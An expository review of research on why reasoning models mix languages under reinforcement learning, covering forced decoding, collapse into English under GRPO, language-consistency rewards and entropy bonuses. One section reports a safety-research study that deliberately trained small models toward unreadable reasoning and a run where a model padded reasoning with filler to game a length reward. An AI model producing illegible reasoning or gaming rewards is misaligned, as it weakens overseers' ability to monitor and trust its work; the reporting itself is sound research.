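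Li and colleagues concede that the 5.6-point loss may have another cause, because blocking a word also disturbs the text. If the model gives "undefined" a high probability, the decoder has to continue with something to which the model gave a low probability, and every later token then depends on that substitute. This kind of experiment can't separate the effect of losing a useful English word from the damage done by an awkward substitute.

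The script-blocking experiment by Wang and colleagues helps with this problem. They used puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The puzzles were in six languages and had two to eight islanders each. The table gives the average accuracy of three distilled R1 models.

| Language of the puzzle | No restriction | Own script only | Latin script only | Chinese characters only |
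|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% |
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% |
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% |

Restricting English, French or Chinese reasoning to its own script changed accuracy by about one percentage point, so blocking tokens does little harm when the model would rarely have used them. This doesn't explain the MATH500 result, because QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages far more often and the block interfered with its reasoning far more.

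The rows for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese are more informative. The models reached 31 to 35% when free to mix languages, and 45 to 59% when restricted to Latin script, even though the restriction kept them from writing as they otherwise would have. They did better when they switched fully to Latin script, which presumably meant English, than when they switched partly.

Some individual results are hard to explain. One model solved 35% of the Arabic puzzles with no restriction on scripts, 66% when the decoder allowed only Arabic, Latin and Chinese scripts, and 81% when it allowed only Arabic and Chinese. The 66% is especially odd, since that restriction removed only scripts that the model had little reason to use. The pattern across the three languages is more reliable than any single figure. That pattern may also be weaker in more capable models. The full R1, which Wang and colleagues did not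 restrict, solved between 81 and 100% of the puzzles at every difficulty level in all six languages.

### A probe that chooses when to switch

If some switches help and others hurt, a decoder that could tell them apart should raise accuracy. Li and colleagues built one in four steps:

1. They collected the places where QwQ-32B-Preview had switched language, and added places where Chinese and English were both likely.
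2. From each place, they let the model finish its solution once with the switch and once without it.
3. They labelled the switch beneficial if only the version with it was correct, harmful if only the version without it was correct, and neutral otherwise.
4. They trained a small network, the probe, to predict the label from the model's internal activations at that point, the direction of the switch, whether it was natural, and how evenly the probability was split between the two languages.

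During decoding, the probe blocked natural switches it classified as harmful and forced switches it classified as beneficial. Average accuracy rose by 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 points on Gaokao Cloze.

The 2.92-point gain on Gaokao Cloze is less than one additional correct answer per test split, since each of the five splits held about 24 of the 118 questions. The standard deviation between splits was 2.12 points. On the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, a probe trained on Gaokao Cloze gained 3.33 points, or one problem, and a probe trained on MATH500 gained nothing.

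It is also unclear whether the probe's judgement produced the gains. Li and colleagues gave each probe a point for every harmful switch it blocked or beneficial switch it added, and subtracted a point for every beneficial switch it blocked or harmful switch it added. The average score per decision on Gaokao Cloze was 0.00014, with a standard deviation of 0.0040 between splits, so good and bad decisions nearly cancelled out. A probe trained on MATH500 scored slightly below zero on Gaokao Cloze, yet its use still coincided with a gain of 2.12 points. Li and colleagues compared the probe only with ordinary and single-language decoding. A comparison with a decoder that switched at random moments would show whether the probe's choices mattered.

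Of 2,670 labelled language switches on Gaokao Cloze, 2,020 (about three quarters) were neutral, meaning they made no difference to whether the answer was right. Another 382 were beneficial and 268 were harmful.

Beneficial switches may outnumber harmful ones partly because of how the experiment works. To test a natural switch, the experiment prevents it by forcing another word, usually in a solution that would otherwise have reached a correct answer. If the forced word spoils the solution for any reason, the original switch looks beneficial. Forcing a different word in the same language at the same place would show how often a disturbance alone changes the outcome.

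### Mixing and difficulty

Other evidence comes from counting mixed text in the model's own reasoning and checking whether it goes with correct answers. These comparisons are complicated by difficulty, because if models mix more on harder problems and also fail more on them, mixing will go with wrong answers even if it does no harm. Wang and colleagues found that mixing mostly increased with the number of islanders in a puzzle. In multiple-choice questions across 15 languages, the 70-billion-parameter R1 model's average language entropy, a measure of mixing, was 0.11 in elementary mathematics, 0.32 in high-school mathematics and 0.39 in college mathematics. Part of this rise could come from symbols, which the language classifier can misidentify.

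Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, tried to account for this. They analysed 80,532 responses from three reasoning models and 120 fine-tuned variants of them, in Amharic, Hindi, Igbo, Indonesian, Malay, Swahili and Yoruba. Their statistical model used features of the language mixing in each response to predict whether the answer was correct, with a separate baseline for each question and each language so that a question that was hard for every model would not by itself make mixing look harmful.

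Two of their measures describe different aspects of mixing. The M-Index measures how evenly a text is divided between N languages with shares p:

M = (1 − Σp²) / ((N − 1) × Σp²)

The I-Index is the share of adjacent token pairs in which the language changes. If the first half of a 1,000-token chain is in English and the second half is in Swahili, its M-Index is 1 and its I-Index is about 0.001. If the language alternates with every token, both indices are 1.

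Models tended to answer correctly when they mixed the languages more evenly, and incorrectly when they switched more densely. Converted from log-odds, the coefficients imply that for a question a model would otherwise answer correctly half the time, an increase of one standard deviation in evenness corresponds to a success rate of about 54%, and the same increase in density to about 48%. Accurate switching, meaning the use of words with the right sense in the other language, had the same positive coefficient as evenness. The main language of the reasoning had the largest effect, with a success rate of about 61% if it was English instead of the language of the prompt.

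These are still correlations. A baseline for each question doesn't account for questions that are hard for only some models, or hard only in Yoruba. Accurate switching is especially difficult to interpret, because a model that understands the question will translate its terms correctly and is also more likely to answer correctly. The ratings came from another language model, Qwen3.5-27B, which may have rated the language more generously when the reasoning was sound. The result for density is less stable than the one for accurate switching. In an earlier set of about 7,000 responses from 15 models, density was not significantly associated with correct answers, but accurate switching still was.

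Lin and Jurgens also tried to teach models to mix languages usefully. They fine-tuned models on reasoning in which a stronger model had mixed languages spontaneously, and separately on English reasoning in which they had replaced randomly chosen steps with translations. Accuracy changed by 0.35 points in the first case and 0.27 in the second, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. If the placement of switches mattered much, we would expect the first method to do clearly better. But this was a weak test of whether placement matters, because neither kind of example changed the models' switching behaviour much.

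### Useful strategy or by-product

Li and colleagues describe mixing as a deliberate strategy. Wang and colleagues suggest that it reflects the language in which a model does much of its internal processing. Wang's group looked for this with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into the token they would predict if the model stopped there. When the 70-billion-parameter model worked on Hindi puzzles, those tokens were mostly in Latin script, and Hindi script appeared only in the last layers. As the puzzles became harder, the share of Latin script rose both inside the model and in its written reasoning.

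Across difficulty levels, the correlations between the two shares ranged from 0.72 to 0.996 for Arabic and Hindi. Each correlation is calculated from only seven levels, and any two quantities that rise steadily with difficulty will correlate strongly. The internal predictions also depend partly on the text the model has already written, so more English in the reasoning would itself lead to more English in those predictions. The result fits the idea that English in the reasoning comes from the model's internal processing, but does not show which came first.

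The two readings are easier to reconcile if we separate the benefit of using a particular language from the benefit of switching between languages. Most of the evidence concerns the benefit of a particular language. Models did better on Arabic, Hindi and Japanese puzzles when they reasoned entirely in Latin script than when they mixed scripts. Staying in Chinese helped on Chinese examination questions. In Lin and Jurgens's analysis, the main language of the reasoning mattered more than any property of the switches. When Li and colleagues gave QwQ-32B-Preview the AIME problems, it solved 53.3% of them in English and 36.7% in Chinese, although it was free to switch to English in the second case. Such an advantage is enough for RLVR to favour moving towards English, even if switching itself doesn't help.

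The evidence that switching itself helps is much weaker. It consists of the probe's small gains and the 5.6-point loss on MATH500, though forced decoding may explain a good part of that loss. DeepSeek's test of its language reward avoids this problem because the model could adapt during training to writing in one language, instead of having words taken away in the middle of a solution. Its accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same. The models and prompts were different, so the two results don't contradict each other. A fairer test than either would be to train two copies of QwQ-32B-Preview on the same Chinese problems, one with the language reward and one without.

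## Models trained on Ukrainian and Korean problems that switched to English

In the DeepSeek and Qwen reasoning models, reinforcement learning mostly left scattered English words in Chinese reasoning. Some smaller models trained on problems in Ukrainian, Korean or German stopped reasoning in those languages and switched to English. The switch earned them reward. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a model loses if training keeps it in the language of the question.

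### Fifteen training runs in five languages

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* provides the most detailed evidence. The researchers used GPT-4o to translate GSM8K, a set of English grade-school word problems, into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian. They retranslated sentences that scored poorly on an automatic quality measure and checked that every number had survived. They then used GRPO to train three small models on one language at a time, without rewarding them for the language they used. OLMo-2 (1 billion parameters) had been trained mostly on English text, while Llama-3.2 (3 billion) and Qwen-2.5 (1.5 billion) had broader multilingual training.

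The table gives each model's accuracy on translated test problems and the share of its words in the question's language, before and after training. The starting values are the final scores minus the reported changes.

| Language | OLMo-2 accuracy (%) | OLMo-2 words in language (%) | Llama-3.2 accuracy (%) | Llama-3.2 words in language (%) | Qwen-2.5 accuracy (%) | Qwen-2.5 words in language (%) |
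|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 25.5 → 59.8 | 75.8 → 0.3 | 62.0 → 69.4 | 95.5 → 94.1 | 62.1 → 63.4 | 92.3 → 92.9 |
| Japanese | 7.2 → 52.6 | 86.2 → 2.3 | 56.0 → 62.6 | 97.0 → 96.4 | 35.6 → 43.1 | 96.5 → 95.8 |
| Korean | 6.6 → 46.5 | 93.7 → 14.3 | 46.8 → 61.3 | 90.5 → 82.4 | 38.7 → 42.2 | 96.7 → 94.3 |
| Thai | 2.5 → 29.7 | 81.7 → 1.4 | 58.3 → 74.6 | 94.2 → 84.1 | 36.6 → 68.3 | 87.2 → 8.3 |
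| Ukrainian | 7.4 → 45.2 | 75.8 → 0.3 | 53.8 → 70.9 | 82.9 → 0.3 | 34.8 → 39.7 | 98.8 → 99.3 |

Llama's run on Ukrainian problems is the one that led the researchers to coin the term cross-lingual collapse. Accuracy rose by 17.1 points to 70.9% while the share of Ukrainian words fell to 0.3%. Both changes happened mainly between training steps 100 and 250. In the example they print, the model reasons in Ukrainian at step 100 and gets the answer wrong, then reasons in English at step 200 and gets it right. (Their main table puts the fall in Ukrainian words at 82.6 points and an appendix table puts it at 97.6, so the starting level is uncertain, but both give the same end point.)

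The same training raised Llama's accuracy on the English versions of the problems only from 80.2% to 80.8%. The model had mostly learned to treat Ukrainian questions more like the English ones it could already solve, rather than become better at arithmetic.

After a collapse, the model answers the user in English too. One model, asked in Japanese about a vase with 4 roses and 7 more dahlias than roses, wrote its entire solution in English. It also called the dahlias daisies, but this didn't affect the total of 15.

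Seven of the 15 runs collapsed: all five of OLMo's, Llama's on Ukrainian and Qwen's on Thai. Each gained more accuracy (17.1 to 45.4 points) than any run that kept its language (1.3 to 16.3 points). But most of OLMo's scores started close to zero, which left a lot of room for improvement. Llama gained 16.3 points on Thai while 84% of its words were still Thai, so a model can gain nearly as much without switching as Llama did on Ukrainian.

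Larger models behaved much the same. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model switched to English on both Chinese and Korean problems, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model stayed above 90% in both languages.

The researchers attribute the pattern to the amount of pre-training text in each language. This fits Chinese and Japanese, which Llama and Qwen kept, but it doesn't explain why Llama stopped using Ukrainian and kept Thai while Qwen did the opposite. The accuracy gap between languages doesn't explain it either, since before training Qwen solved about 37% of the problems in Thai and 35% in Ukrainian, compared with 74% in English.

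The amount of English in the models' answers before training fits the results better. English made up 16.0% of Llama's words on Ukrainian problems and at most 8.8% on problems in the other languages. For Qwen, the share was 9.4% on Thai problems, 7.9% on Chinese ones and only 0.7% on Ukrainian ones. The pattern comes from a handful of runs, and the Llama figure depends on the uncertain starting level, but the pattern is what we would expect from how GRPO works.

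### How a switch to English earns reward

GRPO causes the collapse by creating a feedback loop when a model reasons better in one language than another. A rollout that switches to English is more likely to be correct and receive a positive advantage, so English becomes more common in the next batch.

A simplified calculation shows why this can look sudden. Suppose the model chooses a language once, at the start of each rollout. Let q be the share of rollouts in English, and let p(E) and p(U) be the success rates in English and Ukrainian. The average reward is q × p(E) + (1 − q) × p(U). Its gradient pushes up the log-odds of choosing English in proportion to

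q × (1 − q) × (p(E) − p(U))

With Llama's starting accuracies, the last factor is about 0.26. If 1% of rollouts are in English, the expression is 0.0026. At 50% it is 0.065, or 25 times as large. English therefore spreads slowly at first, then quickly, and slows down again when little Ukrainian is left. If the model never writes in English, q is zero and English doesn't spread, however much better the model's English reasoning would be.

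The researchers illustrate the mechanism with two rollouts for a Korean problem about the ages of two brothers, one in Korean and one in English. Both earn full reward for the answer 32. The example shows that the reward does not depend on language, but it does not show that English rollouts succeed more often.

In a better test, the researchers kept the reward the same and changed only which rollouts Llama learned from. They discarded every rollout in which at least half the words were English and sampled again until they had enough. With this filter, 88% of the model's words were still Ukrainian, so the collapse depended on English rollouts getting into the training batch.

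English rollouts may succeed more often partly because models misread questions in other languages. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2026) identifies failures of understanding as the main cause of the accuracy gap between languages. In its experiments with Qwen3-4B, adding an English translation to the start of the reasoning for only about 20% of the questions worked nearly as well as doing so for all of them. A model that solves a Ukrainian problem in English often restates the question in English first, which may give it some of the same benefit.

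Harder problems can trigger a collapse in a run where the model would otherwise keep its language. After 2,000 steps on Korean GSM8K problems, 94.0% of Qwen's words were Korean. In a run that added about 7,000 harder Korean problems from SimpleRL-Zoo, the share at the same point was 14.5%. That run was more accurate, scoring 47.5% rather than 43.1% on GSM8K and 46.7% rather than 27.1% on the harder MATH500. The researchers argue that difficult problems widen the gap between English and Korean reasoning, which would increase the last factor in the formula above.

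Switching to English probably doesn't explain all of the 19.6-point difference on MATH500, because the added problems also gave the model more relevant practice. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model on Korean solutions without reinforcement learning, including the harder problems raised its MATH500 score from 24.0% to 30.9%, and 94.5% of its words were still Korean.

The switch also carried over to subjects outside the training data. On Korean general-knowledge questions, 23.4% of the words were Korean after training with the harder problems, compared with 71.6% without them. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 31.5% to 33.4%.

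### What it cost to stay in Ukrainian

DeepSeek's language-consistency reward is the obvious remedy, and the researchers tried two versions of it on Llama's Ukrainian run. The proportion reward is

R = correctness + 0.5 × share of words in Ukrainian

The threshold reward instead adds a fixed 0.5 if at least half the words are Ukrainian and the text is longer than ten words or symbols. The length requirement prevents the model from getting the bonus with a very short answer.

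At Llama's starting accuracies, an English rollout receives an average reward of about 0.80. A Ukrainian rollout receives an average of 0.54 for correctness and, if 83% of its words are Ukrainian, another 0.41 for language, for a total of 0.95. Switching to English therefore no longer increases the average reward.

| Training on Ukrainian problems | Accuracy on GSM8K (%) | Ukrainian words (%) | English words (%) |
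|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.8 | 82.9 | 16.0 |
| Correctness reward only | 70.9 | 0.3 | 96.8 |
| With proportion reward | 62.5 | 81.6 | 16.4 |
| With threshold reward | 62.1 | 85.0 | 11.9 |
| Discarding mostly English rollouts | 63.8 | 88.0 | 13.0 |
| With Korean problems added | 72.1 | 0.0 | 98.7 |
| With Korean, Chinese and English problems added | 63.5 | 79.6 | 19.0 |

All the methods that kept the model in Ukrainian ended at 62 to 64% accuracy, 7 to 9 points below the model that collapsed into English. Making sampling less random during training also preserved Ukrainian and lowered accuracy. Because such different methods reached nearly the same accuracy, the loss probably comes from reasoning in Ukrainian rather than from a side effect of any one method. These models still scored 8 to 10 points higher than before training, about half the gain of the collapsed model.

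Mixing languages is the least convincing remedy. Adding Korean problems didn't prevent the collapse, but adding Korean, Chinese and English ones did. It isn't clear why English problems would help a model stay in Ukrainian. The four-language model scored 33.2% on the Ukrainian version of MATH500, slightly below the 35.6% Llama scored before this training.

More training on problems in the target language isn't enough by itself to make a model reason in that language. When researchers trained a distilled R1 model further with GRPO on Korean problems, hoping to encourage Korean reasoning, the share of Korean words fell steeply.

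### German questions that a model answered in English

Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, found the same switch in a European language. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base with GRPO on about 45,000 mathematics problems, with separate runs for the English, Chinese and German versions. They then tested the trained models on MATH500 problems in six languages and used a language classifier to identify the main language of each response.

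| Training | German questions (%) | Chinese questions (%) | English questions (%) | Average of six languages (%) | German questions answered in German (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 38.9 | 49.1 | 30.9 | 94.5 |
| English problems | 50.9 | 53.7 | 62.7 | 55.7 | 96.2 |
| German problems | 60.7 | 61.4 | 62.8 | 61.4 | 0.0 |
| German problems, with a prompt to use the language of the question | 60.8 | 56.0 | 63.8 | 60.5 | 0.0 |
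| German problems, with the prompt and a consistency reward | 49.3 | 51.9 | 62.4 | 52.0 | 99.9 |

The model trained on German problems never answered a German question mainly in German, while the model trained on English problems nearly always did. The model trained on English problems saw no German questions during training, so it could not learn that answering them in English led to higher reward. The model trained on Chinese problems also answered no Chinese or German questions in their own language.

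Training on German problems produced a better model than training on English ones. Huang and colleagues present this as surprising and suggest that German's complex grammar may encourage more flexible reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the German run taught the model to solve foreign-language questions in English. The model's scores ranged only from 60.1% to 62.8% across the six languages, as we would expect if it reasoned in English whatever the language of the question.

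To test whether switching to English helped, the researchers gave correctness and language consistency equal weight in the reward and added a prompt to use the language of the question. The German-trained model's average score fell from 61.4% to 52.0%. Its score fell from 60.7% to 49.3% on German questions, but only from 62.8% to 62.4% on English ones. The extra reward therefore did little harm when the model could keep using English.

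With the prompt but not the reward, the model still answered German questions in English, and its German score didn't change. On Chinese questions, the share of answers in Chinese rose from 4.8% to 52.4%, and accuracy fell from 61.4% to 56.0%. With both the prompt and the reward, 99.8% of the answers were in Chinese and accuracy was 51.9%.

For the 2026 conference version of the paper, Huang and colleagues added a run that rewarded the model for answering in a different language from the question. It averaged 60.0%, 1.4 points below the run with no language reward. Adding a second reward thus lowers the score slightly even when it encourages what the model already tends to do, but rewarding the model for answering in the question's language lowered the score much more, by 9.4 points.

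The paper's worked example is a German problem about a cake sale with 54 biscuits at three for $1, 20 cupcakes at $2 each and 35 brownies at $1 each, less $15 in costs. The model trained without the language reward reasoned in English, kept the German word "Kekse" for the biscuits, and correctly got a profit of $78. The model trained with the reward reasoned in German and got $76, because it charged $2 for each set of three biscuits and halved the number of cupcakes. This misreading of the prices fits the idea that understanding the question is part of the difficulty, but it is only one example.

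### Apple's smaller gap

In the Apple study *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) report a much smaller loss. They trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters on problems in 11 languages. For each suitable combination of model and language, one run rewarded reasoning in English and another rewarded it in the language of the problem. Both rewards worked, with 90.7% of outputs in English under the first and 94.9% in the language of the problem under the second.

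In the languages used for training, English reasoning was better by 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. The gap was largest for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili and smaller for French, Chinese, Japanese and German. Dobler and colleagues conclude that this gap may be acceptable when people want reasoning in their own language.

Some losses were much larger than the average. For Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, reasoning in English scored more than ten points higher on easy mathematics than reasoning in the training language for some languages, including Spanish, Thai and Swahili. When the model trained on Swahili problems with a reward for Swahili reasoning, its scores fell well below their level before this training, while a reward for English reasoning raised them. Each combination had only one run, so some of these extremes may be due to chance.

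Several differences between the studies could explain why Apple's gap is smaller:

- **Training in the language.** Dobler and colleagues point out that much of the earlier work measured native-language reasoning with little or no training in it. Forcing an untrained model to change language does seem to be costly. *LANG* (2026) reports that prompting raised the language consistency of a small Qwen model from 23.3% to 85.1% but lowered accuracy by 11.3%. In *MET* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, prompting cost 2.17 points on average, whereas a trained model reasoned in the user's language about 90% of the time and scored 1.23 points above the untrained one. That last comparison mixes the effect of the language with the benefit of training. This explanation also can't account for the Ukrainian and German results, because those models did train with a language reward.

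- **Choice of languages.** Dobler and colleagues rewarded native-language reasoning only where the untrained model already used the language in at least 2.5% of its outputs. This excluded many combinations in which the loss might have been large. It doesn't explain the German result, though, since Huang and colleagues' model answered 94.5% of German questions in German before training.

- **The reward.** Apple's runs paid the language bonus only for correct answers. In Huang and colleagues' runs, a wrong answer in German could earn at least as much as a correct one in English. Early in training, this favours German whether or not the reasoning works. But once every rollout in a group is in German, they all receive the same language reward, and GRPO subtracts it along with the mean. Correctness then decides the advantages, so the reward design could slow learning but is unlikely to explain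 the whole loss.

- **The problems.** Apple's training tasks were mostly generated puzzles such as mazes, small sudokus, matrix rotations and sums. They started at the lowest difficulty and became harder only when the model got more than 70% of recent attempts right. The other two studies used fixed sets of translated mathematics problems.

The problems seem the most likely explanation. A model needs less language to rotate a matrix than to solve a word problem about biscuit sales, and the adjustable difficulty kept each run close to what the model could manage in that language. Apple's reward also suggests that the gap in accuracy between the native language and English was modest on these tasks. A correct answer in the right format received a reward of 2 if the reasoning was in the rewarded language and 1.5 if it was not. Staying in the native language therefore gave at least as much reward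 on average only if the model's success rate there was at least three quarters of its rate in English. Llama's starting accuracy on Ukrainian GSM8K was about two thirds of its English accuracy, so by this calculation Apple's reward would not have kept it in Ukrainian.

The choice of model probably matters too. Apple's comparison relied heavily on the base versions of Qwen3, which already reasoned in all the tested languages, while the other studies used older models. Training the same model on both kinds of problem would separate the two effects, but no one has done this yet.

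## Small models trained at high temperature that inserted Chinese words

The LessWrong post *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes training runs that produced small models that solved English arithmetic problems correctly but inserted Chinese, Korean and Thai words between the steps. The post came out of the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. Models moved from Ukrainian and German to English because English reasoning earned more reward, but that doesn't explain why these models inserted words from other languages.

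The researchers wanted to produce reasoning that was useful but unreadable, so they could study it before it appeared in larger models. They started with two of DeepSeek's distilled R1 models, built on Qwen models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained them with GRPO, usually on 128 questions per step with five rollouts each. To save computing power, they trained small add-on matrices instead of all the parameters. The questions came from GSM8K and from Big-Math, a larger collection that also contains olympiad problems. They varied the sampling temperature, the KL coefficient and the target length between runs, and used another language model to score the outputs for readability.

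### Nonsense between correct steps

The clearest results on GSM8K came from combining a temperature of 1.5 with an entropy bonus. The bonus was the entropy of the model's token probabilities, summed over the output and multiplied by 0.005, so a model earned more reward for being less certain about each next token. In various runs with these settings, the outputs gradually filled with strange tokens while accuracy stayed level or rose.

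Late in one run, the smaller model had to work out how many weeks of babysitting at $80 a week would pay for an $800 phone after a $240 trade-in. It subtracted 240 from 800, divided 560 by 80 and correctly answered 7. Around these steps it wrote Korean syllables, the Thai word for elephant, Chinese characters and code fragments such as "borderTop" and "MethodInfo".

Some tokens recurred in runs with different random seeds. The most common were "Schedulers", "Illuminate", "-ves", 并不意味 ("does not mean") and 护身 ("protecting the body", as in the Chinese word for an amulet).

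When the researchers lowered the temperature to 1.3 or removed the bonus, they saw little or no nonsense on GSM8K. A small change in temperature can matter this much because the vocabulary is so large. For example, if there is one sensible token and 100,000 others, each a billion times less likely at a temperature of 1, the others have a total probability of 0.01% at that temperature, 1.2% at 1.3 and 9% at 1.5. A solution of 200 tokens would contain two or three nonsense tokens at 1.3 and about 18 at 1.5. Real distributions are less regular, but the total probability of the tail rises this steeply in them too.

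Temperature can't be the whole explanation, since removing the bonus made a difference at 1.5 too. The bonus isn't always necessary either. After a longer run on Big-Math at 1.5 without one, the smaller model wrote some nonsense even when the researchers sampled from it at a temperature of 1. They don't know why the two datasets differed.

The SPAR researchers read the transcripts and concluded that the nonsense did not help the models reason. The arithmetic always appeared in plain English, and the odd tokens at most replaced a name or an opening phrase. Their conclusion is reasonable given the examples, but they did not test it by measuring accuracy with and without the nonsense. They also did not report what share of tokens or responses was affected, so we cannot tell how common the foreign words were, or how much of the nonsense was foreign words rather than code.

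The researchers call the high temperature somewhat unrealistic and note that developers don't normally combine GRPO with an entropy bonus. The temperature garbled the final answers as well as the reasoning. The runs show that a small model can learn to write useless foreign words without losing accuracy, but not that ordinary training produces them.

### Rewarding distance from the original model

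The researchers also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, with coefficients from −0.001 to −0.1, which rewarded the model for moving away from the reference model. Many of these models still solved the problems, then added long strings of random or repeated tokens. One correctly calculated that a week of after-work activities took 8 hours and, after some confusion about the required answer format, repeated an exclamation mark and a dollar sign for hundreds of tokens.

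Adding junk at the end is an easy way to increase this reward, because it raises the divergence without disturbing the calculation. At a temperature of 0.3, however, the output of models trained with coefficients such as −0.05 often remained fully readable after two passes through GSM8K. The researchers suggest that the models explored too little at this low temperature to find the junk. The softmax formula supports this explanation, because a token that is a thousand times less likely than the most likely one at a temperature of 1 is ten billion times less likely at 0.3. The model will practically never sample such a token, and GRPO can only reinforce what the model samples.

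Training the model to hit a target length had a different effect. In these runs, the reward for a correct answer fell by 0.002 for every token by which the output missed the target. After about 30,000 problems with a target of 50 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model had mostly stopped calculating and was padding its reasoning to exactly 50 tokens with ordinary English filler. When asked how many metres one runner beat another by, it wrote a few empty sentences and answered 14, though the correct answer was 56.

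### Why a useless token should not spread

With five rollouts per question, suppose four are correct. The mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.8) / 0.4 = +0.5 and the wrong one gets (0 − 0.8) / 0.4 = −2. If a token has no connection with correctness, it appears in a correct rollout 80% of the time and in the wrong one 20% of the time. Its average push is

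0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 2 = 0

For such a token to become more common, something else has to tip the balance.

Chance can reinforce a nonsense token for a while. A token that has appeared in ten unrelated rollouts has an 11% probability of having appeared only in correct ones, in which case its pushes so far add up to +5. With tens of thousands of rare tokens in the vocabulary, this will happen to some of them. But chance should favour different tokens in each run, and 并不意味 and 护身 returned with different seeds. The original model may already have given these tokens more probability than other nonsense, so that they appeared in more rollouts early on. The SPAR researchers propose checking this but did not do so.

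A slight correlation with success would also be enough to make the token more common. If rollouts containing the token are correct a share s of the time, its average push is (s − 0.8) / 0.4. At 84% that is +0.1, and at 70% it is −0.25. A negative push seems more likely for nonsense, which can derail a calculation, but the transcripts suggest how this penalty might disappear. Sampling at a temperature of 1.5 puts nonsense in the model's own text, and training rewards the model for carrying on correctly afterwards. Once it can do that, nonsense tokens no longer make its answers less accurate, and even a weak pressure in their favor will make them more common.

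### How an entropy bonus feeds the tail

The bonus supplied that pressure in the GSM8K runs, and GRPO could have magnified it, as it can magnify DeepSeek's language reward. In an invented example, all five rollouts are correct, and the entropy sums to 60 in each of the first four and to 90 in the fifth. With a coefficient of 0.005, the bonus adds 0.30 to each of the first four rewards and 0.45 to the fifth. The first four rollouts then get advantages of −0.5 each, and the fifth gets +2, which applies to every token in it, including any nonsense. This calculation assumes that the bonus enters the reward before GRPO standardises it, as the post's description implies.

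An entropy bonus also favours very unlikely tokens over sensible alternatives. If a model moves 1% of its probability to a single token, that token contributes 0.046 to the entropy. If it spreads the same 1% evenly over 100,000 tokens, they contribute 0.161, about three and a half times as much. If Chinese tokens make up a similar share of these older Qwen models' vocabulary as of Qwen3's, an even spread would include many of them, but it would not explain why the same few recurred.

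In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from this leak. They argue, much as Aboulalaâ does, that even a tiny leak adds up over a long output. If 0.1% of the probability goes to invalid tokens at each step, only about 2% of 4,000-token chains contain no invalid tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on competition mathematics with different limits on output length. Small bonuses raised accuracy at a limit of 512 tokens, but every bonus they tried lowered it at 4,096 tokens and above. On a puzzle that asks for a target number made from given numbers, their largest bonus lowered accuracy by 64.1 points at a limit of 512 tokens, nearly all the accuracy that training without it had achieved.

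When they instead rewarded entropy only among the model's most plausible tokens, the model did better than with an ordinary entropy bonus or none. This is good evidence that the trouble comes from low-probability tokens and not from exploration itself. But they are too pessimistic in assuming that one bad token ruins the whole chain of thought, since the babysitting transcript contains dozens and still ends in the right answer.

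An entropy bonus can also make a model's output unreadable. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a bonus coefficient of 0.005. By step 40, the probabilities for the first word of an answer were nearly uniform over the vocabulary, many meaningless tokens ranked near the top, and the output was mostly gibberish. A coefficient of 0.001 did not cause this.

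The SPAR models kept their accuracy with the same nominal coefficient, but the two bonuses worked differently. Jiang and colleagues averaged the entropy over the output and added it directly to the training objective, so the gradient flattened the whole distribution at every position. SPAR's bonus was a sum, and because it was part of the reward, it could act only through the tokens the model sampled. This may be why it produced scattered nonsense instead of a collapse.

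### Rare tokens in correct answers

Developers usually train without an entropy bonus, but rare, wrong tokens still appear in their correct rollouts. In one example from *STAPO* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), the model wrote "Let n yea the number of sides". It had sampled "y", which had a probability of 0.0003%, where "be" had 88%. The final answer was correct, so the update made "y" more likely there. In another example, a model correctly factorised 6,901 as 67 × 103, then added "− 1" to the equation, although the minus sign had a probability of only 0.02%.

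The update from such a token is unusually large. The gradient on a sampled token's own logit is A × (1 − p), where A is the advantage and p the token's probability. A token at 99% therefore gets a hundredth of the push that a very rare one gets. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, identify this as a general problem in GRPO training, and Yang and colleagues measured a gradient over all parameters that was roughly proportional to 1 − p. The other candidates matter as well. Liu and colleagues give the size of the gradient on all the logits together as

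|A| × √(1 − 2p + Σq²)

where the sum runs over the probabilities q of every token in the vocabulary. (This leaves out a correction for changes to the model since it wrote the rollout.) For the misspelling, the formula gives 1.33 times the advantage, compared with 0.14 for "be". The gradient is largest when the model is confident about the next token and samples something else.

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that tokens with probabilities below 20% dominated the update. The norm of their gradient was about four times that of the full gradient, presumably because other tokens' gradients partly cancel it. Tokens with probabilities above 80% produced a gradient half the size of the full one.

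A larger gradient enlarges the upward push on "y" after a right answer and the downward push after a wrong one equally, so the average push is still zero. But chance has a larger effect, so a rare token can rise further before appearing in wrong answers pushes it back down.

Liu and colleagues tried to remove these updates. They called a token spurious if it was in a correct answer, had a probability below 0.2%, and appeared where the model was relatively confident. Ignoring these tokens during training had a large effect on Qwen3 base models, though they made up only about 0.01% of the text. The table compares the resulting models' average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks with that of models trained with JustRL, a closely related recipe that ignores no tokens.

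| Model | JustRL, temperature 1, no cut | STAPO, temperature 1, no cut | JustRL, temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9 | STAPO, temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 31.1% | 36.9% | 34.7% | 36.7% |
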